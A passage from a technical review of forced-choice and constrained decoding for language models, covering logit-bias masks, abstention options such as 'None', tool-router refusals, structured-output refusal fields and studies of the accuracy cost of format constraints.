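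The test is strict because a single small dip makes a curve fail. The choices were far from random. A simple statistical model that knew each version's rank separated wins from losses with a score of 0.918, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the ranks.

A flat curve also passes the test, so a model that always answered "A" would produce a win rate of 0.5 at every step and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity. Position bias can also lower the score. If a model chooses the fourth version in both orders but answers "A" in both orders for the fifth, the win rate drops from 1 to 0.5 and the curve fails.

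Ajayi and colleagues found that pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4-Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. It helped five of the six models they tested both ways, but GLM-4.5's rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Forcing an answer at the first token most resembles the runs without reasoning, which were usually less coherent.

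### The case for forced choice

Forced choice is a standard method in experiments with people. A neutral option lets respondents avoid the effort of deciding, and "it depends" answers are hard to rank. When every respondent must pick from the same two options, researchers can compare the answers directly and detect leanings too weak for people to mention unprompted. But *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites survey research warning that forced choice may replace one kind of response effect with another.

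*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences between films, argues that training teaches language models to hedge when asked for a value judgement, and that forcing a choice between two options gets past this habit. It also cites evidence that combining many pairwise choices into a ranking is more reliable than asking a model to assign ratings.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest results on this side in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. They asked models about social groups in two ways, using the prompt to force a choice in both. In the first, they asked about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, yes or no. In the second, they asked the model to choose between two people, such as whether the school should hire Mary or James. They scored the difference in treatment from −1 to 1, where 0 means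 no difference.

In scenarios where being chosen is an advantage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.00 when asked about men and women separately and 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose between them. All ten main models also showed more stereotyping on two sets of sentence pairs when they had to compare the sentences, and most of this bias would not have shown up in single questions.

The models reasoned before they answered. When Marcuzzi and colleagues had them answer directly, the leanings were much smaller, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.77 to 0.24. A one-token answer forced by logit bias leaves no room for reasoning, so it may reveal less of a leaning than the same choice forced only through the prompt.

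The other result concerns a neutral option, "Prefer not to answer". Llama-3.1-70B chose it 91.9% of the time in those scenarios, and its remaining answers scored 0.33. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the option's effect on the remaining choices as marginal. That fits the sentence pairs, where most scores rose or barely changed. But on BBQ, a set of questions that give too little information to answer, the skew fell by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten models. Some of the skew in the forced choices on BBQ therefore came from answers that the models would have withheld if given the option.

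Whether that makes the forced result wrong depends on how it is used. If a company's software will make a model choose between two job applicants, the forced leaning is the one that affects people, so an auditor should measure that leaning. If the question is what the model would tell a user who asks for its view, the withheld answers matter more.

Forcing also works well for predicting how people answer surveys. Ahnert and colleagues used eight methods to produce 32 million simulated answers. They gave each model a description of a real respondent and compared its prediction with that person's answer. The table shows the estimated gain over the ordinary first-token readout on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each answer option equal weight. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

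| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US attitudes, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on the first token | 0.082* | 0.051* | 0.066 | −0.032* |
| Listed option inside JSON | 0.148* | 0.242* | 0.218* | 0.015 |
| Reasoning, then a listed option, inside JSON | 0.138* | 0.219* | 0.196* | 0.052* |
| Free text, classified afterwards | 0.127* | 0.215* | 0.184* | 0.037* |

The JSON methods combined prompt instructions with a restricted decoder. Choosing a listed option this way matched or beat free text on the three votes and took far less computation. Having the model write a probability for every option worked best overall for the spread of answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state.

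The mask on the first token is the method closest to logit bias, and it gained much less. A mask can't change the odds between options, so its advantage over the plain readout probably came from cases where the returned list of tokens left out some options. The study therefore supports letting the model write a complete listed option in a format it knows more strongly than it supports forcing a bare first token.

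The task also suits forced choice unusually well because the people in these surveys picked from the same lists, so a restricted answer has the same form as the human answer it predicts. Ahnert and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to studies of a model's own alignment. *QSTN* (2025), a program for giving questionnaires to models, supports probability readouts, restricted answers and free text, so a researcher can run one questionnaire in several ways and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

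Studies of models' own values disagree even on the direction in which forced choice shifts the answers. *GYROval* cites one study in which forced answers moved closer to random choice after corrections for option order and labels, another in which cultural leanings were stronger without fixed options, and a third that found fairly consistent results across formats. No general correction can convert the share of forced answers each option receives into the share it would receive if the model answered freely.

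### Four ways to get the same share

A model that wouldn't have chosen "A" or "B" may have had any of several reasons. Suppose four models answer the question about cars, where "A" is a ban and "B" is no ban. Each gives "A" a probability of 0.03 and "B" 0.02, and the remaining 0.95 goes to a different reply:

| Reason | What the model would have written | Forced share of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Both would be equally good" | 60% |
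| Incomparability | "Clean air and easy access can't be ranked against each other" | 60% |
| Refusal | "I don't take sides on this" | 60% |
| Ignorance | "I'd need to know how people travel there" | 60% |

The Thurstonian formula converts all four shares into the same slight preference for a ban, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, but a small improvement to one option can help distinguish them. If two options are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one should make the model prefer it. If the model can't rank them at all, it may remain undecided even after a small improvement to one.

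*Utility Engineering* reports that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The paper interprets the answers at $3,000 as indifference, but incomparability would produce the same pattern, because a large enough change in the amount can lead to a clear choice in either case. Offering $3,100 would be more informative, because an indifferent model that prefers more money should then take the cash in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, that would rule out exact indifference, though the model might just fail to respond to such a small difference.

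A model that lacks the information to choose between options needs more facts. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added enough context to determine the right answer, the gap between separate and comparative questions was no longer significant. In those cases, the models had lacked information, and the forced choice had recorded their default answers.

A model that refuses to choose between options may or may not have a clear ranking of them. For example, a model that won't say whether a city should ban cars might readily say which of two policies would cut traffic more, which would show that it can compare them. A researcher needs to see how the model would have replied without being forced to pick a letter before deciding which question to ask next.

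## Adding an option to decline

When a model is forced to answer with a letter, the answer doesn't show whether the model had no preference, didn't know or would have declined. The obvious fix is to permit an abstention, such as "None", "Unknown" or "Depends".

Without an option to decline, a masked model can't refuse, however likely it was to do so before the mask was applied. Telling the model in the prompt to answer "None" if neither option fits doesn't help unless the developer also permits the token "None".

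### Why "None" doesn't collect the refusals

Permitting "None" lets the model decline, but it doesn't restore what the model would have done without the constraint. In the example about cars, the letters have a combined probability of 0.02, and 68% of the model's unconstrained replies choose neither letter. Those replies begin with "I" or "It", which the mask removes. Although they mean something similar to "None", the probability of "None" increases only in proportion to its own probability as a first token.

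Suppose the prompt now offers "None" as a third answer, and the letters keep their combined 0.02. The forced rate of declining then depends on how likely the model is to begin with that exact word:

| Probability of "None" as the first token | Forced share of "None" |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 33% |
| 0.0425 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 83% |

Only the third row matches the free replies, and nothing in the arithmetic makes the model more likely to produce that result. When its answers are forced, the model can decline far too rarely or far too often.

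A developer could correct the average by giving "None" a larger bias than the letters. An extra 1.45 would raise the second row from 33% to 68%. But it would also multiply the odds of "None" by 4.25 on every other prompt, including those where "A" is clearly right. The model would decline more often without becoming better at declining when it should.

### Ten tools or "None"

Declining matters when a model can use tools, such as a weather service or a calculator. A router chooses which tool to call for each request, and should call nothing if no tool fits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how a mask affects this choice when "None" is a permitted answer.

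The test used three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and 200 user requests from the MetaTool benchmark. Each request appeared once with a list of ten tools that included the right one, and once with ten other tools, where the correct answer was "None". Lee ran the requests in English and in Korean translation, leaving the tool names and instructions in English. Each model answered everything at temperature 0 with five random seeds, for a total of 36,000 requests.

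The prompt told the model to return "None" if no tool applied, and for any given item it was identical in three conditions. Under free generation, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the one-line condition, the software stopped it at the first line break. In the constrained condition, the model also had one line, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Three conditions give three differences in accuracy:

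$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \text{one-line} - \text{free}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = \text{constrained} - \text{one-line}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \text{constrained} - \text{free} = \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{mask}}$$

A study that compared only free and constrained answers would attribute the total change to the mask, although some of it comes from cutting the answer short. The first three columns of numbers below show the change in abstention accuracy, the percentage of requests without a suitable tool on which the model correctly declined. The last column shows the total change in accuracy on requests that did need a tool.

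| Model and language | Stopping after one line | Adding the mask | Total | Tool selection, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

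Abstention accuracy fell significantly in four of the six rows and didn't rise significantly in any. In the worst case, the 0.6B model in English correctly declined 65.0% of the time when it wrote freely and 35.5% under the mask, even though "None" was always available. For the same model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered accuracy by 20 points, and adding the mask raised it by almost as much. The middle condition matters because comparing only free and constrained answers would have shown no effect.

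These models probably declined more readily than they would in ordinary use, because only the prompts without a suitable tool included worked examples answered "None", with two in each.

Tool selection improved in every row. For the 4B model, most of the gain came from stopping after one line. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee counted as wrong, so it may have been better at choosing tools than its free score suggests.

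The constraint also made the two smaller models more likely to call a tool when none was suitable. The share of their outputs that did so was 17 to 24 percentage points higher than in the free condition. Whether the constraint improves accuracy overall depends on how many of a router's requests need no tool. For the 0.6B model in English, it increases the number of correct choices only if fewer than about 37% of requests need no tool. This calculation treats a needless call as no worse than a missed one, which is wrong if the tool can send money or delete files.

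### Readable answers or better decisions

To see what the mask had fixed, Lee examined the 698 abstentions that were wrong in the one-line condition and right under the mask, counting each request separately for each model, language and seed. In 545 of them, the one-line output contained no readable answer. None was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected on a technicality. Lee concludes that the mask makes output readable but does not change the model's judgement.

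The remaining 153 outputs had been readable but wrong, so about one repair in five changed a decision. Judging by the accuracy figures, the mask also turned nearly 1,200 correct abstentions into tool calls.

A further analysis of sixteen models gives the repair explanation less support. If the mask mainly fixes unreadable output, it should help most where unreadable output caused the errors. But unreadable and readable errors predicted its benefit about equally well, so the mask may help more where a model made more errors of either kind. Lee acknowledges this and relies on the counts of individual repairs instead.

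The prompt format probably matters too. Lee sent the prompts as plain text for the models to continue, whereas most applications send chat messages. When the 0.6B model received the English requests as chat messages, its share of unreadable outputs fell from 48.5% to 1.8%, so a mask would have few outputs to fix. Lee didn't test the mask with chat messages, so its effect on abstention in that format is unknown.

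### When the discarded probability matters

Lee also recorded how much first-token probability the mask would discard (1 − α). In an exploratory analysis, the discarded probability didn't predict the mask's effect on an item below about 0.48 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.52), but predicted it strongly above that. A threshold near one half is plausible at temperature 0, because the model's top token is more likely to be forbidden when forbidden tokens hold most of the probability.

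But 0.48 isn't a safe limit. Lee also took the abstentions that a model got right in both languages and grouped them by discarded mass. For the 1.7B model in English, the mask turned 13.6% of those with a discarded mass below 0.03 into errors, and 61.5% of those between 0.20 and 0.33. The measure covers only the first token, so it excludes any effect of the mask later in a tool's name.

A large discarded mass also doesn't show whether the mask will help or hurt. In the 4B model, both broken and repaired abstentions became more common as the discarded mass rose.

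Using chat messages raised the discarded probability for all three models. For the 4B model in English, the median rose from 0.27 to 0.99, because in chat the models tended to repeat the prompt's "tool:" before answering. Nearly all the discarded probability may therefore belong to an opening phrase rather than a refusal.

Lee had registered two predictions about language before collecting the data, and both failed. Since the permitted answers were in English, a Korean request should leave more probability on other tokens, and the mask should therefore break more Korean abstentions. The discarded mass was indeed higher in Korean for all three models. But among the abstentions that a model got right in both languages, the mask broke more in English for two of the three:

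| Model | Correct in both languages | Broken only in English | Broken only in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 375 | 100 | 15 |
| 1.7B | 550 | 50 | 65 |
| 4B | 480 | 59 | 4 |

The difference for the 1.7B model isn't statistically significant. Contrary to the other prediction, the discarded mass didn't account for the difference between the languages. English abstentions were still more likely to break at the same discarded mass in all three models. A developer therefore can't work out from α alone how many correct refusals a mask will break, and has to measure this on real requests.

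### Models that take the option whenever they see it

Training a model to decline can make it decline too often. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. Distillation can make a model less likely to decline, so a natural remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data.

Rath tried training SmolLM2-1.7B to choose an "unknown" option when a question couldn't be answered. Questions from the bias test BBQ that gave too little information to answer made up 1% to 7% of the training data, and their target was the letter of the "unknown" option. In one version, each of these questions also had a twin that supplied the missing information and showed the correct answer.

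Rath then gave the models 2,376 science questions from the easier part of ARC, each with a correct answer among its four options. In a second run, Rath added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never right.

| Training | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, five options | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary examples only | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
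| With 1% refusals | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| With 2% refusals | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| With 5% refusals | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| With 7% refusals | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |
| With 5% refusals and answered twins | 75% | 55% | 36.4% |

Rath calls this behavior "option capture". The models could still answer the questions, as the first column of results shows, but they had learned to choose an abstention option when one was offered. Adding the answered twins reduced the problem on these science questions but did not eliminate it.

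On BBQ, the models trained on refusals without twins chose "unknown" for at least 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer. When the question supplied that information, they picked a person no more than about 3% of the time. Their scores on common measures of bias still improved, because a model that always declines never chooses the stereotyped answer.

The format of the examples seems to matter. When Rath presented the 5% of refusals in a mixture of letters, free text and shuffled options, the model chose the extra option on only 4.9% of the harder ARC questions, compared with 7.1% for the original model. But it did not preserve the original model's pattern of refusals on BBQ.

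Some small models behave this way without any refusal training from the researcher. The ordinary instruction-tuned SmolLM2-360M chose "Cannot be determined" for 93.4% of the harder ARC questions, while Gemma-2-2B did so for 6.1%.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose answer was always "True" or "False". Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same change had little effect on four-option exam questions. On the logic problems, the models chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

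When Ling and colleagues removed "Unknown" and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models were able to answer but had a bias towards abstaining. That is too strong for many of these problems, because a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed between "True" and "False" on the rest would also score about 66%. The models' written reasoning is better evidence for their conclusion, since it had reached the correct answer in 40.6% of the cases where the final answer was "Unknown".

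Rath and Ling and colleagues offered the option to decline in the prompt, without using a mask. A mask, or an equal logit bias on every option, would preserve any excessive preference the model has for "Unknown".

### Testing with and without a right answer

Testing whether a model can judge when to decline requires both questions that have a right option and questions that don't. A model that always answers "None" gets a perfect score if no question has a right option, and a model that never answers "None" can get one if every question does.

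In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and made a second version of each question by deleting the correct option. The prompt told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and said that a wrong choice would lose a point but abstaining would not. The models could reason in writing before answering.

All nine models still chose wrong options, on between 9.9% and 52.2% of the questions. GPT-5-mini had answered 97.5% of the original questions correctly but picked a wrong option on 14.4% of the altered ones. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because Kim and Jung found that the models also chose a wrong option on 8.6% to 45.5% of the questions that each had solved in all three earlier runs.

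The instruction's wording made a large difference. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned that there might be no valid answer, and 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect.

A simple summary is the rate of declining on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. Suppose one model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 85% of answerable ones, while another declines 60% and 5%. The first model looks safer in a test of only unanswerable questions, but its difference is 5 points and the second model's is 55. For Rath's model with 5% refusals and no twins, the difference on BBQ was near zero because both rates were close to 100% and almost identical.

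A developer can build such a test by copying ordinary questions and deleting the right option from each copy. Someone needs to check the remaining options, since one may be equivalent to the deleted answer. Both versions should run with the same prompt, permitted set and bias as the finished system, because a rate measured without a mask may change when the mask is applied.

If the software samples its answers, these tests need repeated runs as a baseline, just as swap tests do. When Rath reran OLMo-2-1B, changing only the random seed, 27% of its refusals on BBQ became stereotyped answers. For the two models that declined most reliably, the figure was below 1%.

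### Refusals outside the required format

Some commercial services let a model refuse without following the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate "refusal" value in the response, which a program can check before it reads the answer. According to OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, the service returns this value when the model declines for safety reasons, because a refusal may not fit the developer's JSON schema.

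Anthropic's service marks a refusal in the field that records why the model stopped, and the response also includes the policy category behind the refusal. Anthropic warns on its *Structured outputs* page that the text may then not match the schema, because the refusal takes precedence. The request still returns a success code, and the developer pays for the tokens. A monitoring system that counts only errors will therefore miss refusals. Anthropic points this out in its advice on handling refusals and recommends tracking them separately.

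Unlike an abstention option, a separate refusal doesn't compete with "A" and "B" for probability in the answer field, but it covers fewer cases. Suppose a schema allows only "A" or "B" as the answer to the question about cars. If the model would otherwise have written "It depends on the city", there is no safety reason to refuse, so it returns a letter instead of a refusal. OpenAI's guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema.

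For such cases, the guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence. The schema must allow that reply, for instance by accepting "null" as well as the listed options. But "null" is then an option to abstain and, as with "None", the model may choose it too rarely or too often. Reasoning first might help it decide. On Anthropic's service, the schema restricts only the final output, so Claude can still think freely before choosing.

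A developer who forces a letter with logit bias shouldn't count on getting a separate refusal, because OpenAI's guide describes that feature for JSON output, not for one-token answers under a bias of 100. On a self-hosted server, a mask that covers the whole output prevents the model from declining unless the developer adds a way to do so. One solution is to send each prompt a second time without the mask and check whether the model declines. The program can then store three results separately: the chosen option, an abstention because no option fits, and a refusal to answer.

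## Whether constraints cost accuracy, and when to apply them

A mask that turns correct refusals into tool calls might also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because a fixed format can change the prompt, the tokens the model can write, how much room it has to work through the problem, and how a program scores the reply, all at the same time.

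### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with increasingly strict formats on five models. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes a service return valid JSON. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On Last Letter, a puzzle where the model joins the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode.

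That collapse happened because GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before working through the problem. When the task was only to pick a label, JSON mode sometimes helped a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts didn't match. He works for .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his objection is easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B included the instruction to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON, the fields or any particular tool. Tam and colleagues had measured 70.1% for this model on Last Letter in free text and 7.6% in JSON mode. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the required JSON, and the model scored 77% with a mask and 73%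 without one. The difference is about six answers out of 150, too few to show that masks help, but the large loss in JSON mode had disappeared.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues later repeated the complaint in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, listing weakly controlled comparisons among the possible faults of earlier studies on both sides. Tam and colleagues themselves found a much smaller effect when they tried GPT-4o-mini with a strictly enforced schema. With the schema, the model scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K than it did with free text, and 3.0 points higher on Last Letter.

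### Two ways a format could do harm

Constraints may reduce accuracy for two reasons. A mask may remove the tokens the model would otherwise have generated, so the model has to continue from text to which it assigned low probability. The format may also leave too little room for reasoning, whether or not a mask enforces it.

An example from Reddy and colleagues fits both explanations. They asked a model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with a single "answer" field. The permitted mass was near zero for the first few tokens. With the mask applied, the model answered 27 instead of the correct 14. The low permitted mass may have caused the error. But 27 is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step, so the model may just have had no room to finish the calculation.

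A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more by writing out its reasoning before it answers. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation of why grammars that allow only a final answer weaken reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a model with a finite set of outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers however long the input is. A grammar that allows only "A" or "B" is an extreme case.

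Constraints may reduce accuracy most in small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that these models may need to write down partial results, and it warns of wrong answers in a valid format, which a format check won't catch.

If the decoder were the main cause of the accuracy loss, the methods described earlier for correcting the odds between whole answers would recover most of it. Those methods can't help when the constraint keeps the model from working out the answer before giving it.

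### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues sent the same prompts with and without a mask, so any difference had to come from the decoder. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the three reasoning tasks, the format had one field for reasoning and another for the answer.

Prompting the six open models for the format, with its grammar and examples, lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect was present without the mask in 36 of these and appeared only with the mask in the other three.

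Across all their prompt versions, the averages for the open models were:

| Condition | Output in the required format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The mask made far more replies usable by a program, but slightly fewer replies were correct. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if the reply broke the format, so unreadable output doesn't explain the low score in the middle row.

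The request for a format may do its harm by disrupting the model's reasoning. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of comparisons, and the median change was a cut of 162 tokens. Answers that had been right in free text went wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. However, harder questions could also cause both the length changes and the errors.

The four closed models behaved differently. The table shows the average change from free text, in percentage points:

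| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Three of the four models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. Some of the gains on logic puzzles seem to be real, because the template led the models to work through the clues more reliably. All four are small or fast versions from before the latest generation. The researchers couldn't tell whether special training or something else had made the newer models resistant.

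GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML and by 28.7 when it enforced LaTeX, but rose by 2.2 when it enforced JSON. Requesting XML without enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, so the mask caused nearly all of the XML loss. Under the mask, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output focused on JSON. The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same XML prompt.

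Reddy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about open models. They tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Requesting JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 76.0% to 70.8% with the request and to 47.6% when the mask was added.

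Lee and colleagues used the same set of problems. Requesting JSON lowered their open models' accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 4.3. This further drop was larger than their overall average for masks, but much smaller than the one Reddy and colleagues found. The gap between the two studies may be partly because newer models handle masks better, and scoring may also matter. Lee and colleagues had a model judge whether two mathematical expressions were equal. A program they had used earlier missed correct answers in unusual notation, which made the average loss from requesting a format on these problems appear to be 10.1 points instead of 6.6.

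These results differ too much for 1.6 points to be a general estimate of the accuracy lost by using a mask. Neither study measures the effect of forcing a letter at the first token, because both formats gave the model space to reason before the answer.

### An argument that masks can't lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask does no harm in a fair comparison. Their proof uses the formula for step-by-step masking from the section on longer answers. If *s*\* is the correct answer, its probability under the mask is

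$$q(s^*) = \frac{p(s^*)}{\alpha_1\,\alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n} \;\ge\; p(s^*)$$

Each permitted mass is at most 1, so dividing by these masses either raises the probability of *s*\* or leaves it unchanged. The proof requires that the mask permits the correct answer, and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same in both conditions.

In the second section's example, a mask makes each answer letter 50 times as likely, whether it is correct or wrong.

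The experiments tested ten open models, mainly on GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names. With the prompt and format fixed, masked output scored at least as well as free output throughout. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish masks that enforce only a format from masks that also exclude impossible answers. The largest gain from excluding impossible answers was 17.4 points, for Llama3-8B on Last Letter. It scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON, and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters.

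That rule could correct wrong answers. One model listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". Requiring four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". Other repairs only removed spaces between letters, which ordinary code could do afterwards.

A smaller test on film reviews comes closest to forcing a model to answer with a letter. Nguyen and colleagues had four Qwen models label each review "Positive" or "Negative". Allowing only those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth, presumably because the models were already following the instruction. When the researchers allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", while the prompt still specified the original labels, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A developer who forces labels should therefore allow the words specified in the prompt.

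### What the argument leaves out

The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies passed the format check. The check rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in a Markdown code fence. Strict scoring makes sense if the code fence would crash a developer's program, but the gain doesn't show that the mask improved Gemma's arithmetic. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in any format, so they could find a small loss where strict scoring would have shown a gain.

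The choice of scoring matters just as much for a single letter. Suppose "B" is the right answer to the question about cars. The model opens with a bare "B" in 0.5% of its free replies, and the mask raises this to 25%. But 25.5% of the free replies eventually choose "B", so scoring the whole reply would show no gain from the mask.

If the mask excludes the correct answer, that answer's probability falls to zero. This happens whenever all the listed options are wrong, unless the developer also permits a reply such as "None". The same problem can arise in programming, where *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) finds that rules that reject some valid programs along with the invalid ones can make a model much worse at writing code that does what the user wants.

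A mask can also allow the right answer but block the way the model would have written it. When Reddy and colleagues required answers to GSM8K problems to be JSON integers instead of strings, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy under the mask dropped from 49.4% to 45.9%. JSON puts quotation marks around strings but not integers, so the model may have been about to write a quotation mark that the stricter mask blocked. Nguyen and colleagues also required integers on GSM8K and found the rule useful because it changed answers such as "28.00" to the "28" their scoring expected.

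The proof compares two answers that follow the same reasoning, so it doesn't cover the accuracy lost when the model skips the reasoning. Logit bias ordinarily causes this loss on a hard question, because it forces the model to give a letter as its first token.

The guarantee is also only about the correct answer's probability, which can rise while the answer drops in rank. If "Charge drivers" is the correct answer in the earlier example, step-by-step masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.17 but gives "Ban diesels" a much higher one. Greedy decoding then returns the wrong answer, and so would a majority vote over many masked samples.

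A narrow version of the guarantee holds for greedy decoding. If the model's unconstrained reply is correct and the mask permits every token of it, the mask changes nothing, because each token was the model's first choice. The guarantee doesn't cover a correct reply worded differently from the permitted options, such as "I'd charge drivers". Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their tests and accepted only replies in the required format, so those tests had little chance of revealing a loss of accuracy.

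### Reasoning first

Researchers who disagree about the cause recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model reason before the mask takes effect. Reddy and colleagues call their version Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. It has two steps:

1. The model answers the prompt freely, with no mask. This reply is the draft.
2. The model receives the prompt and the draft, and writes the final output under the mask.

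The mask permits the same tokens as before, but the model gives them different probabilities because the preceding text has changed. An opening brace is unlikely when the model still has to solve an equation, but likely once it has written the solution and only the JSON remains. On the competition problems, the permitted mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

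Results on GSM8K, counting only answers that were both correct and in the required format, were as follows:

| Model | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Part of the gain from drafting comes from generating more text. On the competition problems, a draft raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 15.0% to 38.2%. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total of 600 tokens, the scores were 14.0% and 17.4%. The two smallest models differed, however, and with 900 tokens in total, a draft still raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 6.4% to 15.8%.

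The second step also loses some correct answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's drafts were right on 76.0% of the competition problems, but its final outputs were right on 58.6%. Reddy and colleagues traced this in four models and found that 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, while wrong drafts almost never did. A developer who keeps the draft can compare it with the final output and catch some of these errors.

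Lee and colleagues tried a similar procedure in which the first prompt didn't mention the format. Compared with asking for everything in one reply, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in two. It usually brought the open models back to their free-text accuracy or above it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, avoid the delay of a second call by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the mask on. A poorly chosen trigger can cut the reasoning short. If the trigger were an opening brace, for instance, a model that wrote one mid-calculation would have to answer immediately. In their later experiments, they used the token that normally ends a reply, so the mask started only when the model was about to stop. This added fewer than 15 tokens to the output.

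### Choosing where the mask starts

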